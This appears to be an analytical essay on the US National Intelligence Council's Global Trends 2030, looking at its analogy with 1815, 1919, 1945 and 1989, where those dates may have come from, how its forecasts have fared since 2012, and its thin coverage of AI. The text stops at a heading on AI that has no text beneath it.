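# The 1815, 1919, 1945 and 1989 analogy in the US intelligence report Global Trends 2030, and its bearing on AI

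## What the 2012 report said and where its dates came from

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) is a public study by US intelligence analysts of how the world might change over the following 15 to 20 years. In the opening letter, the council's chairman, Christopher Kojm, wrote that humanity was at a "critical juncture", and in the executive summary the council compared the present with 1815, 1919, 1945 and 1989. In 1815, 1919 and 1945, statesmen were arranging the peace after the Napoleonic Wars, the First World War and the Second World War. In 1989, communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and the Cold War neared its end.

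A critical juncture is a fairly short period in which choices are unusually likely to shape outcomes for a long time after. Many people now describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in similar language, as a turning point equal to or greater than 1815, 1919, 1945 or 1989. The council wrote several different things in 2012, and it is hard to judge whether these people are borrowing its reasoning or need their own without knowing what it wrote.

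### The council and its report

The National Intelligence Council (NIC) is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. By 2012 it had existed for more than three decades. Its senior analysts, the National Intelligence Officers, each cover a region or a subject. According to the *Claremont Review of Books*' review of the report, the NIC calls itself the centre for long-term strategy analysis in US intelligence. Defense Media Network described the council as the main way the intelligence community communicates in unclassified form.

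Global Trends is the NIC's best-known public product. The first edition dates from 1996–97, and a new one has followed roughly every four years. The NIC counted the 2012 edition as the fifth, but Stewart Patrick, in *Through the Glass Darkly*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, counted it as the sixth and described the exercise as crystal-ball gazing. The NIC had already disclaimed prediction, which it wrote "would be an impossible feat", and said it was offering a framework for thinking about possible futures.

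Kojm addressed the report to decision-makers "whether in government or outside", and hoped it would get them to plan for the long term. The NIC launched it on 10 December 2012 at a two-day conference with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and says on its web page that the edition is the most widely disseminated in the series. Mathew Burrows, the NIC's counselor, was the principal author. Before publication, the NIC took a draft to meetings in close to 20 countries and ran a public blog with more than 140 posts. It also consulted scientists at Sandia, Oak Ridge and NASA, along with entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley, because it wanted to cover disruptive technology more fully than earlier editions had.

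The report sorts its material by how sure the council was of it. At the firm end are four "megatrends", which the council thought virtually certain:

- Individuals would gain power as poverty fell and the global middle class grew.
- Power among states would spread out until no country was hegemonic, and some of it would pass from states to informal networks.
- Populations would age, migrate and move to cities, with about 60 per cent of people living in urban areas by 2030.
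- Demand for food, water and energy would rise by about 35, 40 and 50 per cent.

The report then lists six "game-changers", which the council posed as questions because it did not know the answers. Would a crisis-prone world economy collapse, or would several centres of growth make it more resilient? Would governments and international institutions adapt fast enough? Would shifts in power bring more wars, and would instability in the Middle East and South Asia spread? Would new technologies arrive in time to raise productivity and relieve the strain of population growth, urbanisation and climate change? Could the United States work with new partners to reinvent the international system?

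The council sketched four possible worlds for 2030, based on different answers to these questions. In "Stalled Engines", its most plausible worst case, the United States turns inward, globalisation stalls and the risk of war between states rises. In "Fusion", the most plausible best case, China and the United States cooperate and others follow. In "Gini-Out-of-the-Bottle", named after the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, some countries win big, others fail, and social tension grows within countries. In "Nonstate World", private actors, helped by new technologies, take the lead on global problems. The council expected the real future to mix elements of all four.

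The megatrends alone were enough to guarantee a transformed world, but what kind of world depended on the game-changers and, in Kojm's phrase, "above all human agency". The discussion of junctures belongs to this undecided part of the report. It was also a response to an academic review of the earlier editions, which the NIC had commissioned. The reviewers felt that the word "trends" suggested more continuity than change, and they wanted more about crises and discontinuities.

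### The passages about a turning point

Readers often confuse several passages that make different comparisons. The earliest is in Kojm's letter, where he wrote, "We are at a critical juncture in human history", and added that it could lead to "widely contrasting futures". He named no years and no single cause. Later in the letter he wrote that the United States "also stands at a critical juncture", a much smaller claim about one country's foreign policy. This claim introduces a chapter on the American role, which the council included partly because overseas readers had complained that earlier editions left it out.

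The NIC had already used the phrase "critical juncture" in *Global Governance 2025: At a Critical Juncture*, a report it published with the European Union Institute for Security Studies in September 2010. A juncture may last some years, so finding one in both 2010 and 2012 is not a contradiction. But the repetition makes it harder to read Kojm's sentence as a discovery about 2012 in particular.

On page xii of the executive summary, the council wrote that the present recalls earlier transition points, such as 1815, 1919, 1945 and 1989, when the way forward was unclear and the world might have gone in more than one direction. The sentence prepares the reader for the four scenarios. Someone who remembers how little anyone knew in 1919 about the next twenty years may be readier to take four incompatible pictures of 2030 seriously. The four years are only examples, and the sentence doesn't rank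 the present above or below them.

The introduction, on page 1, compares the coming change with the political and economic revolutions of the late 18th century, when the French Revolution took place and Britain began to industrialise. This is a far larger claim than a comparison with 1815 or 1945, because the peacemakers of those years rearranged relations among states, whereas industrialisation changed how most people lived and which parts of the world were rich. The executive summary takes a similarly long view when it says that the spread of power to Asia and to individuals would largely reverse "the historic rise of the West since 1750". The council used the late 18th century to convey the size of the change and the four dates to convey how undecided the outcome was, so merging the two comparisons gives the four dates a scale that the council did not attach to them.

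The chapter on the world economy has another parallel, which the council credited to "some experts". In the late 19th century Britain's economic dominance gave way to a world of several competing powers, and American dominance might be going the same way. The similarities included fast globalisation, rapid technological development, growing rivalry among the great powers, and even quarrels over intellectual property rights that no government could enforce abroad. The council also set out differences here. The gold standard at the time kept central banks from steadying their economies, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank did not yet exist.

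In the same pages, the council wrote that a war involving great powers was "not inconceivable" but would almost certainly not be a world war with all the major powers engaged. Three of its four transition points, 1815, 1919 and 1945, came at the end of wars on roughly that scale. The council therefore compared the present to those years without expecting the kind of war that had led to those transitions.

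The chapter on the role of the United States repeats the sentence about transition points on page 105, but lists only 1815, 1919 and 1945. The council added that these transitions were extended and proceeded partly by trial and error. This usefully corrects the executive summary, where four bare dates can suggest four moments of decision. It also makes the comparison harder to test, because a transition that lasts many years has no obvious date by which it should be visible. The shorter list is more consistent, since each of its years followed a general war among the great powers and 1989 did not.

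A box on the next page develops the parallel with 1815. After the Napoleonic Wars, the great powers tried to manage the peace settlement by consulting one another, an arrangement historians call the Concert of Europe. The report uses the word again in its chapter on governance, where the council hoped for "a new concert among newer and established powers" that would make international institutions work better.

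By itself, the sentence naming the four years makes only the modest claim that the outcome was open, which the council hoped would encourage people to act. But the future is open in quiet years too, so the comparison is informative only if the future was more open in 2012 than in, say, 1975 or 2005, and a list of famous dates cannot show that it was.

The council expected governments to adjust the existing international order, meaning the basic rules and institutions for relations among states, rather than create a new one. Its forecast bore little resemblance to the founding of the United Nations. Rising economies would probably get more weight in the UN Security Council, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund by 2030, most likely after a crisis forced the change. The council considered the new powers "status quo-oriented" because they benefited from the existing arrangements.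 As its baseline, it expected cooperation among governments to be "at best limited".

### Technology and AI in the report

Technology played some part in the council's thinking about what was causing change. Communications technology helped to move power towards networks, and cheaper weapons put large-scale violence within reach of small groups. But when the council made technology one of its six game-changers, it treated it mainly as a possible remedy, asking whether breakthroughs would come soon enough to solve problems that had arisen elsewhere.

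The council came closest to treating technology as a source of upheaval when it discussed information technology and the state. It consulted technologists, who foresaw a global revolution that would make states and older institutions less influential within a couple of decades, and political scientists, who doubted that networks of citizens could replace state power. Both groups accepted that information technology raised the potential for "more frequent discontinuous change in the international system", because it allowed people to respond almost instantly and to organise in large numbers across borders. They were thinking of people with phones and networks, as in the recent Arab Spring.

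Global Trends 2030 gives AI very little space. On page 85 the NIC mentioned it as an aid to sorting through data. In the pages on robotics, 87 and 88, the NIC was cautious about how far and how fast machines would take over human work. It was a little bolder in the economics chapter, where it warned that robotics and other advanced manufacturing techniques would probably eliminate many jobs in the short to medium term. This was a concern about the labour market, and the NIC set it beside competition from a billion additional workers in developing countries.

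The council listed developments that would give individuals and groups new capabilities. After cloud computing, mobile devices and cheap storage, it included "bots", programs that run automated tasks on the internet. It suggested that, given enough data, bots might take on complicated, long-running jobs for a person or a network of people. That is a fair description of the AI agents that companies sell in 2026. The council gave the idea a few lines and did not connect it with any turning point in history.

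By contrast, the report gives hydraulic fracturing a full page, including the volumes of fluid and sand that go down a well. The council also listed American energy independence, but not AI, among the seven "tectonic shifts" it expected by 2030. The report therefore doesn't directly support the idea that AI makes the present a turning point, and anyone who extends its comparison to AI has to supply the argument.

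### Where the years came from

The NIC cited no source for its list. The most likely influence is G. John Ikenberry, a Princeton political scientist whose book *After Victory* (2001) is about what the winners of major wars do with their power. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry listed "the great postwar moments" the book had examined: 1815, 1919, 1945 and the end of the Cold War. The NIC's list is the same, with 1989 standing for the end of the Cold War.

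The difference between the council's two versions also has a counterpart in the book. Ikenberry told *Ny Tid*, a Norwegian periodical, that he had closely analysed three moments "after victory", in 1815, 1919 and 1945, and then related them to the situation at the end of the Cold War. A reader of *After Victory* could easily list either three years or four, depending on whether they grouped the last case with the others.

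Ikenberry had also led quarterly meetings for the NIC over the previous decade, according to the report's acknowledgements (p. 134). The NIC's analysts therefore had many opportunities to learn about these cases from the person who had done most to group them together.

The matching dates and the decade of meetings make Ikenberry's influence probable, but they do not establish it. The dates are well known, and the subject is older than Ikenberry's book. K. J. Holsti (2002), reviewing *After Victory*, recalled that Arnold Wolfers had complained in 1962 that scholars neglected the rare occasions after great wars when statesmen gather to remake the rules of international politics. An analyst with a general training in diplomatic history could have chosen the same years without Ikenberry's influence.

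If the council did take the list from Ikenberry, it used the dates differently. In his account, these are moments when the old order has been swept away and newly powerful states shape a new one. The council drew on the uncertainty of those years but not on the role of the victors. In 2012 no country had just won a great war, and the council expected that by 2030 none would be strong enough to dominate the rest.

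## What made 1815, 1919, 1945 and 1989 turning points

The council did not explain what made its four years important. The list probably came from the work of Ikenberry, who tried to explain in *After Victory* how a victory becomes a lasting order and why the settlement of 1945 lasted so well.

### From victory to order

In Ikenberry's account, a major war destroys the rules and institutions by which states had dealt with one another and abruptly redistributes power, giving the winner what he called a "windfall". The winner can then dominate other states by using its strength to prevail in every later dispute, abandon them and go home, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they accept.

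Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so the winner has to reassure them before they will commit themselves. It does this by joining alliances and organisations whose rules restrict how it may use its power. In return, the other states bind themselves to arrangements that suit the winner. The winner gives up some gains now for an order that may outlast its period of greatest strength. Ikenberry compared the result to a constitution. A party that loses an election will usually accept defeat if the victors have limited power over it and it can hope to win next time. International institutions can likewise "limit the returns to power".

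How far this goes depends on how unequal the states are and whether they are democracies. A much stronger winner can make more concessions, and its weaker partners have more reason to want limits on it. Ikenberry thought democracies make more believable promises, partly because outsiders can see how they reach decisions and can try to influence those decisions. Once the institutions exist, states build further ties around them, which makes them steadily harder to replace.

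In the book's first chapter, Ikenberry listed 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945 as critical turning points. He focused on the last three because the leading states in those years tried to restrain power through institutions, whereas earlier peacemakers had mainly divided and balanced power. He was more guarded about 1989, writing that many observers saw it as the latest such moment.

### The four years

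The Congress of Vienna met from the autumn of 1814 to June 1815. Britain was the leading power among the states that had defeated Napoleon, and it accepted limits on its freedom of action to keep the other great powers working together. But most of those powers were monarchies whose policy could change with the ruler's mood. Ikenberry's example is Tsar Alexander I of Russia, whose foreign policy was personal and eccentric. A proposal for a general guarantee of security failed, he argued, mainly because such governments could not bind themselves, but the Concert of Europe survived. Alex Roland, a military historian who reviewed Ikenberry's book for *American Diplomacy*, remarked that calling the Concert an institutional order was more illustrative than original.

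Conditions were better in 1919. The United States had become the strongest power, and the main Western victors were democracies. President Woodrow Wilson proposed the League of Nations, a permanent organisation whose members would settle disputes and protect one another against attack. European leaders wanted an American commitment to their security, and Ikenberry believed a bargain was within reach. He blamed its failure on Wilson's inflexible ideas about law and institutions, clumsy use of American power and missed opportunities, as well as conflicting interests among the allies, which made a bargain harder to reach. In March 1920 the Senate fell seven votes short of the two-thirds majority needed to ratify the peace treaty, and the United States never joined the League.

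By 1945 the European powers were exhausted and American dominance was far greater than in 1919. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations, the NATO alliance and a security treaty with Japan. According to Roland, Ikenberry distinguished an order that contained the communist bloc by traditional means from a Western order that joined the United States, Western Europe and Japan in an open economy with common rules. The Western order best fits his theory.

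The year 1989 fits the pattern badly. Power did shift suddenly, because the Soviet bloc collapsed and left the United States without an equal. But there had been no general war, and the Western institutions were intact, so the winners had little need to found a new order and mostly extended the one they had. NATO took in former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and governments added new bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Ikenberry thought the Western institutions even affected how the Cold War ended. In his account, Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO because they judged that countries tied into such institutions were less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. The abstract of the book's 2019 edition still describes the end of the Cold War as a "big bang" reminiscent of 1815, 1919 and 1945. That description is fair about how suddenly power shifted,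 but it leaves out that the Western half of the old order survived.

These cases support the theory's account of how institutional the settlements were better than its account of how long they lasted. The settlements became more institutional as the leading state grew stronger and more of the participants became democracies. But the peace of 1815 lasted longer than that of 1919, even though conditions were more favourable in 1919, and Ikenberry had to explain the failure of 1919 largely by the mistakes of individuals. That makes the theory less useful for forecasting, although it helps the council, which wanted examples of years when the result depended on what people did.

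The evidence from 1989 is also open to dispute. Some realists, who explain international order mainly by the distribution of power, expected NATO to decay once the Soviet threat had gone. NATO survived, and Ikenberry counted this as evidence for his theory. Other realists replied that the American lead was so large that nobody saw any point in organising against it. Both explanations predict that the Western order would survive the 1990s. Their predictions differ only once the American lead shrinks, which the council expected to happen by 2030.

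### How long a juncture lasts

Ikenberry's sequence begins with a victory, so we need a more general definition to judge whether 2012, a year without one, was a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, complained that political scientists used the term casually. They defined it more strictly as a period in which people's choices are substantially more likely to affect a particular outcome than before or afterwards. The period must also be short compared with the process it starts.

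This definition requires specifying an outcome, because a crisis that transforms a country's party system may leave its courts untouched. Kojm's phrase about a juncture in "human history" doesn't specify any. The definition doesn't require change, so a period still counts if people seriously consider an alternative and then restore the old arrangement.

Capoccia and Kelemen also distinguished critical junctures from tipping points. When a slow cause builds for decades and then crosses a threshold, the resulting change may be dramatic, but there was no short period in which choices mattered more than usual. The council's megatrends are slow causes of this kind. They might produce a very different world by 2030 without making 2012 a critical juncture, so the council's case has to rest on its game-changers.

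To compare junctures, Capoccia and Kelemen used two measures. The "probability jump" is larger when the juncture raises the probability of the outcome by more and leaves it closer to certain. "Temporal leverage" is the length of time from the end of the juncture to the outcome, divided by the length of the juncture. They combined the two in a formula:

criticalness = [(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(T₁ / T₀)

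Here P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is how long the juncture lasts, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The natural logarithm, ln, keeps very old events from ranking as the most critical simply because they are old. In one of their examples, a decision taken years in advance raises the probability of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.6, and another taken hours in advance raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The first part of the formula comes to about 0.33 for the early decision and 0.05 for the late one, so the early decision is more critical even before time is considered. They meant the formula as an aid to argument and did not want historians to calculate scores.

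Temporal leverage still gives a rough check on the council's comparison. The Congress of Vienna took about nine months, and the great powers then kept the peace among themselves for about 38 years, until the crisis of 1853 that led to the Crimean War. The ratio of peace to negotiation was about 51. The Paris peace conference took about a year and the order it created lasted about 20 years, so its ratio was about 20.

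The council never defined how long its own juncture would last. If it lasted the full 15 to 20 years the report covers, the order that followed would have to last 300 to 400 years to match the ratio for Paris. Matching the ratio for Vienna would take roughly 760 to 1,000 years, and nobody at the council suggested that an order would last for centuries.

These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the choice of dates. If Vienna's peace is measured to the next general war, in 1914, its ratio rises to about 132. If the juncture includes the congresses the powers held up to 1822, the ratio falls to about 4. The lower figure fits the council's account best, since it described the earlier transitions as extended and partly a matter of trial and error. At that ratio, a juncture of 15 to 20 years would need to shape the following 60 to 80 years, which is plausible. But a comparison between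 such long transitions loses much of the urgency that "juncture" suggests.

Some scholars accept long junctures. Those in Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier's well-known study of Latin America last from nine to 23 years. Capoccia and Kelemen were sceptical, because the longer a period goes on, the more time there is for the ordinary constraints to return. They preferred cases like January 1933 in Germany, when about a dozen men determined whether Hitler would become chancellor. A military government was still possible at the start of that month, and the regime that followed lasted twelve years, 144 times as long as the juncture.

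Capoccia and Kelemen's work on European law includes a case much closer to the council's time scale. The European Court of Justice established the supremacy of European law over national law between about 1963 and 1979. They doubted that these sixteen years were a critical juncture, since the court had a steady supply of cases and could have done this earlier or later. They instead identified the juncture as the drafting of one article in the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which let national courts refer questions to the European court. A low-level German customs official had suggested the article, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. Because governments can miss the importance of such a decision, an official announcement that a juncture has arrived is weak evidence either way.

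### Comparing 2012 with the four years

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May offered decision-makers a method for handling such comparisons. As *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) summarises it, decision-makers list how each past case resembles the present and how it differs, then work out what those similarities and differences imply. Doing this for several cases makes it harder for one favourite analogy to dominate their thinking.

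The council mostly used its four years for one similarity, the uncertainty of the outcome. A fuller comparison might look like this:

| Year | Similarity to 2012 | Difference from 2012 | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | Several major powers with different kinds of government had to manage their relations | They had just won a long war together, and Britain led | Consultation can work among unlike states, but those of 2012 had no shared victory to build on |
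| 1919 | Nobody could be sure how large a role the United States would accept | Empires had collapsed and much of Europe's map was unsettled | American domestic politics can decide the result |
| 1945 | A severe economic crisis had discredited some existing arrangements | American dominance was overwhelming, and the old institutions had failed | New institutions would be much harder to found in 2012 |
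| 1989 | No great war had occurred, and the main institutions still worked | One bloc collapsed quickly, which increased American dominance | Governments are likely to extend or adjust what exists |

The differences matter more than the similarities because several of them concern the causes of change. By Ikenberry's reasoning, a leading state can build a new order most easily when it is far ahead of the others. If he was right, and power was going to spread as the council expected, 2012 was a poor time to found an order like that of 1945. In that case, the council's modest forecast of institutional reform was more sensible than its analogy with 1815, 1919, 1945 and 1989.

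In March 2013, Hélène Lavoix of Red Analysis found the choice of years puzzling because the world had not recently been through a global systemic war, one that involves most of the great powers and breaks the existing order. This is the most obvious difference between those years and the time of the report. Her objection fully applies to the council's shorter list, which leaves out 1989, the one year not tied to such a war.

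A defender of the council could reply that it compared only how open the future was and never claimed that a settlement was due. The year 1989 gives this reply some support, because it suggests that the future can be open without a great war. No systemic war preceded 1989, yet within months governments were discussing a confederation of the two German states, a neutral united Germany and a united Germany inside NATO. People in power considered all three options and rejected the first two, which is the kind of evidence that Capoccia and Kelemen wanted for a critical juncture.

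But something had to loosen the constraints. In 1989 it was plainly the collapse of Soviet control over Eastern Europe. The council named no comparable event for 2012. The best candidate is probably the 2008 financial crisis, but that had left the major states and their alliances in place. The reply therefore answers the objection that there had been no war, but it doesn't explain why the future was more open in 2012 than usual.

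The council did not compare the present to Europe on the eve of the First World War, which a Lowy Institute review of *The Coming Storm*, by the historian Odd Arne Westad, describes as the closest parallel. That comparison draws attention to preventing a systemic war, whereas comparisons to 1815, 1919 and 1945 draw attention to the arrangements that follow one.

### The years that are not on the list

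Historians know that 1815, 1919, 1945 and 1989 were important because they know what came next. The council chose these years with that hindsight, then compared them with a year whose results nobody could know. This makes the present look more important than it may prove to be. A fair sample would include periods that felt just as uncertain but led to little. Capoccia and Kelemen warned that leaving out such near misses is a form of selection bias.

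The choice of years also reflects a habit among international relations scholars. Buzan and Lawson (2012), in *Rethinking Benchmark Dates in International Relations*, found that these scholars organise most of their work around 1500, 1648, 1919, 1945 and 1989. Apart from 1500, when European sailors were opening routes to the Americas and the Indian Ocean, each date marks the end of a major conflict. Buzan and Lawson argued that the list gives too much weight to wars, peace settlements and modern Europe, and too little to economic and social change.

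Buzan and Lawson's alternative ranks clusters of change by depth and global reach. The top rank contains 1500, 1860 and 1942. They use 1860 to stand for the spread of industry, nationalism, railways and the telegraph in the 19th century, and deliberately chose a date without a famous event so that readers would think about the whole process. Of the council's four years, 1945 belongs to the top rank because of the upheaval around it, while 1815 and 1919 fall within clusters of the second. They put 1989 in the third because they considered a change in the number of great powers the least important kind of structural change. A later paper, *Twentieth Century Benchmark Dates in International Relations*, likewise argues that the changes around the Second World War went deeper than those around the First World War or the Cold War.

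This ranking is a judgement, which Buzan and Lawson offered as a provocation. It also measures how much changed, whereas the council had in mind how open the future was. The future may have been wide open in 1919 even if the settlement changed less than people hoped. Their advice about recent events is a stronger objection to the council's list. They suggested waiting perhaps thirty years before treating a date as a turning point, and thought scholars had done so too early with 1989. Only 23 years had passed since 1989 when the council listed it. By the same rule, nobody could properly judge 2012 until about 2042.

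The analogy depends heavily on the choice of years. In 1848 revolutions broke out across much of Europe, and the future must have looked at least as open as in 1815, but within about two years the old rulers had recovered most of their power. In 1971 the United States stopped converting dollars into gold for foreign governments. This ended a central rule of the monetary system designed in 1944, without a war or a peace conference, and the International Monetary Fund continued to operate. That makes 1971 a closer match for the council's own forecast of institutional reform than any of the four years it chose. The crisis of 2008 was too recent for Buzan and Lawson to judge, although they thought it might prove to be part of a longer shift of power away from the West.

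## What has happened since 2012, and how often such claims are made

Buzan and Lawson's rule would delay any verdict on 2012 until about 2042. But the council also made more specific forecasts, most of which run only to 2030, and events up to late 2026 are enough to test several.

### The forecasts and the record

In 2012 the National Intelligence Council wrote that the emerging powers wanted leading places in bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank, but had no competing vision of how the world should run. But in *Emerging Dynamics*, a chapter of its 2021 edition, the council expected the United States and China to be "supporting competing visions of the international system and governance". It thought Russia wanted a protectorate over much of Eurasia, while China wanted other countries to accept its one-party rule and its preferential trading system.

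If anything, this mistake supports the claim that 2012 was a critical juncture, because rival plans for the international order leave the future more open than contented rising powers would. But the mistake weakens the council's case for predicting modest reform of the existing institutions, because that case relied on the rising powers being content.

The council thought a great-power war unlikely, and by late 2026 no great power had fought another directly. However, Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and NATO countries have armed Ukraine against it. Fourteen years without a great-power war is also only weak evidence that the risk was low, because that outcome would be likely even at a much higher risk. The chance of it would be about 93 per cent if the risk were 0.5 per cent a year, and still about 75 per cent if the risk were 2 per cent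 a year.

Two political scientists had raised doubts about such forecasts on the report's own blog in August 2012. One of them, Jack Levy, agreed that a great-power war was unlikely, but imagined what bloggers might have written in August 1912. The European great powers had then been at peace with one another for over four decades, the longest such period in four centuries. Their four wars since the Congress of Vienna had lasted less than a year on average. They had settled crises over Morocco and Bosnia peacefully, Britain and Germany traded heavily, and well-known books argued that war no longer made economic sense. Levy thought the trend towards peace was in many respects stronger in 1912 than in 2012, yet the First World War began within two years.

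William Thompson, who had written a book with Levy on the history of war, admitted that political scientists are not very good at forecasting conflict two decades ahead, partly because they lack suitable theories. Like Levy, he doubted the method more than the conclusion, since both expected war between industrialised major powers to remain too costly to be likely.

The council also expected the United States to remain "first among equals" in 2030. This is hard to judge. The United States is plausibly first, since it still has the largest economy at market exchange rates and the most far-reaching military. But "equals" implies several powers of similar weight, and only China comes close.

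The forecast about China's economy is easier to check. The council wrote that China would probably overtake the United States a few years before 2030, but did not specify a measure in that sentence. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China, China had already overtaken the United States by the second half of the 2010s. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund estimated China's output on this measure at about $41 trillion, a third more than America's. At market exchange rates, it estimated China's output at about $19.4 trillion and America's at $30.6 trillion. China's output in dollars would have to grow roughly ten percentage points a year faster than America's to catch up by 2030, so the forecast will almost certainly fail on this measure.

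The council may have been correcting an earlier error. The National Intelligence Council had commissioned an academic review of the first four editions, which it described in *Track Record of Global Trends Works*. The reviewers found that the council had foreseen the direction of change but tended to underestimate the speed. China's power in particular had "consistently increased faster than expected". An analyst who had just read that would be inclined to choose an earlier date for China's overtaking.

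Parts of the worst scenario, Stalled Engines, now look familiar, though the scenarios were not forecasts. In it, a severe pandemic leads rich countries to wall themselves off from poorer ones, and the United States turns inward. COVID-19 arrived in 2020, and under President Donald Trump the United States raised tariffs and left several international agreements. In the scenario, the euro zone also unravels and the American oil and gas boom fizzles out, but neither happened. With four very different scenarios, some details were bound to come true. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council wrote in *The COVID-19 Factor* that earlier editions had imagined pandemics, but that it had "lacked a full picture" of how disruptive one could be.

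### Burrows changes his mind

Mathew Burrows, the 2012 report's principal author, soon became much more pessimistic. *Global risks 2035* (Burrows, 2016), which he wrote at the Atlantic Council, called the increased risk of major conflict the biggest change in the world since 2012. In 2012, he wrote, a large war between NATO and Russia or China had been "close to unthinkable", but the post-Cold War security order had since broken down. He thought observers had underestimated how much Russia, China and other powers resented Western dominance. He considered the situation more dangerous than the Cold War between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, when each side knew which regions the other considered off limits.

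Burrows's main scenario was partly right. He expected the proposed transpacific and transatlantic trade agreements to fail or shrink, and they broadly did. He also expected Britain to keep its access to the European single market after leaving the EU, but it left on harder terms. Less than two months before Trump's first election, he warned that globalisation could reverse quickly if the United States put high tariffs on Chinese goods, broke with its European allies and quarrelled with its neighbours over immigration.

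Three years later, Burrows (2019), in *Global risks 2035 update*, thought the world was slipping into a "new bipolarity", with China at the centre of one economic sphere and the United States and Europe at the centre of the other. He compared the military side of this rivalry with the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. His view also went against the council's expectation in 2012 that power would spread among many states and networks.

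In 2019 Burrows wrote that international cooperation has tended to grow in spurts once the existing system has failed badly, and he gave the years after Napoleon's defeat and after 1945 as examples. He feared that by the time climate change caused such a failure, countries would be looking after only themselves. In 2012 the council had used 1815 and 1945 as examples of an open future. Burrows now used them as examples of cooperation that came only after a catastrophe, which is much closer to Ikenberry's account. On this reading, the years after 2012 look more like the period before a major war than the peace settlement after one.

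If the post-Cold War order broke down between 2012 and 2016, the council was right that something important was about to change. But the Russian leadership's decision to seize Crimea in early 2014 fits Capoccia and Kelemen's definition of a critical juncture better than anything in 2012.

### A historic break in every edition

Burrows had also led the work on the 2004 edition, according to Defense One (2020). The executive summary of that edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Mapping the Global Future*, opens with a similar claim, that international alignments had not been in such flux "since the formation of the Western alliance system in 1949". Burrows and his colleagues compared the rise of China and India to that of a united Germany in the 19th century and the United States in the early 20th, but they thought a great-power conflict was less likely to escalate into total war than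 at any time in the past century.

The 2008 edition, *Global Trends 2025*, invoked the end of the Second World War. In its executive summary, which the Atlantic Council has published online, the National Intelligence Council (NIC) expected the international system built after that war to be "almost unrecognizable by 2025". The NIC's chairman went further on the report's web page, writing that the whole system "will be revolutionized". In the executive summary, the NIC mentioned 1914–1918 only to say that it did not expect a complete breakdown of that kind.

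The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* (2017) said that the era of American dominance after the Cold War was drawing to a close, and that the rules-based order dating from 1945 was "perhaps" ending too. *Key Themes*, the introduction to the 2021 edition, called COVID-19 the most significant single global disruption since the Second World War. Elsewhere, the same edition forecast that competition for global influence would reach its highest level since the Cold War.

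All five editions from 2004 to 2021, including the one from 2012, therefore described some kind of historic break. Such an announcement is informative only if the council is more likely to make it at a real turning point than in an ordinary period. Suppose the council always announces a break at a real turning point, but also does so in 80 per cent of ordinary periods. A reader who thought a turning point 20 per cent likely before reading the report should then raise that estimate to only about 24 per cent. If the council announced a break in just 10 per cent of ordinary periods, the estimate should rise to about 71 per cent. These rates are invented, and five editions are too few to estimate the real ones, but none of the five described the world as fairly settled.

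When the 2008 edition came out, *The Washington Diplomat*'s *Intelligence Report Forecasts Transforming Trends Ahead* (2009) remarked that predictions of the death of the world order appear periodically "without producing an actual corpse". The deadline for that edition has now passed. In 2025 the UN Security Council had the same five permanent members as in 2008, and the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO were all still operating. These institutions were under serious strain but still recognisable.

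The council has a reasonable defence. Its five announcements were not identical, since they concerned shifting alliances in 2004, the end of an era in 2017 and a pandemic in 2021. Several of these periods may really have been unsettled. The 2008 edition appeared during a financial crisis, and the 2021 edition during a pandemic that had already killed more than 2.5 million people. The editions also cover overlapping periods, so all five may have correctly described the same long transition away from Western dominance.

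But this defence makes 2012 less special. The 2004 edition looked ahead to 2020 and the 2021 edition to 2040, so the transition might last as long as 36 years. Capoccia and Kelemen were already sceptical of a juncture lasting 16 years. A transition that long also gives someone deciding what to do in 2012 no reason to think choices mattered more then than in 2006 or 2019, because it covers all three years.

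The National Intelligence Council could also reply that it wanted to get people to plan. According to its *Foreword* to the 2021 edition, the series is meant for policymakers early in each administration, as they work out their national security strategy. Gregory Treverton, the chairman in 2017, called that year's edition "an invitation" to debate, and his team dropped the target year from the title because it suggested false precision. Such a report can be useful even in a quiet year. But a report that appears every four years to make officials think about change will tend to emphasise change whether or not the moment is unusual, so that emphasis is weak evidence that the moment is unusual. Treverton also warned that people can confuse "recent, dramatic events with the more important ones".

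### Forecasts that nobody can score

In 2012, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who is known for testing experts' predictions, criticised the series in *Foreign Policy* for making forecasts too vague to score. They wanted the NIC to attach numerical probabilities to clearly defined events, so that it could later measure its accuracy and improve.

Some claims in Global Trends 2030 are easier to test than others. Anyone can check whether China's economy has passed America's, once they have settled on a measure. It is much less clear what would show that the United States was not "first among equals", or that humanity was not at a critical juncture. The council can say it was right about the juncture if things change dramatically, and if they don't, it can say that people made good choices or that the transition is still under way.

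A vague claim can still be true, and some important questions are hard to turn into precise forecasts. But the council could have made its claim more precise. For example, it could have given the probability that a major power would leave the UN by 2030, or that two nuclear powers would fight a war causing more than a thousand deaths, and compared these with the probabilities for a typical earlier eighteen-year period. A large difference would have supported the claim that the future was unusually open, and readers in 2030 could have checked part of the reasoning.

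The National Intelligence Council may not publish another Global Trends report. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation of her office and closed the Strategic Futures Group, the council team that produced the reports. Her office said that the draft of the next edition violated professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. Gabbard withheld the draft, so outsiders could not check the accusation.

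### From world orders to AI

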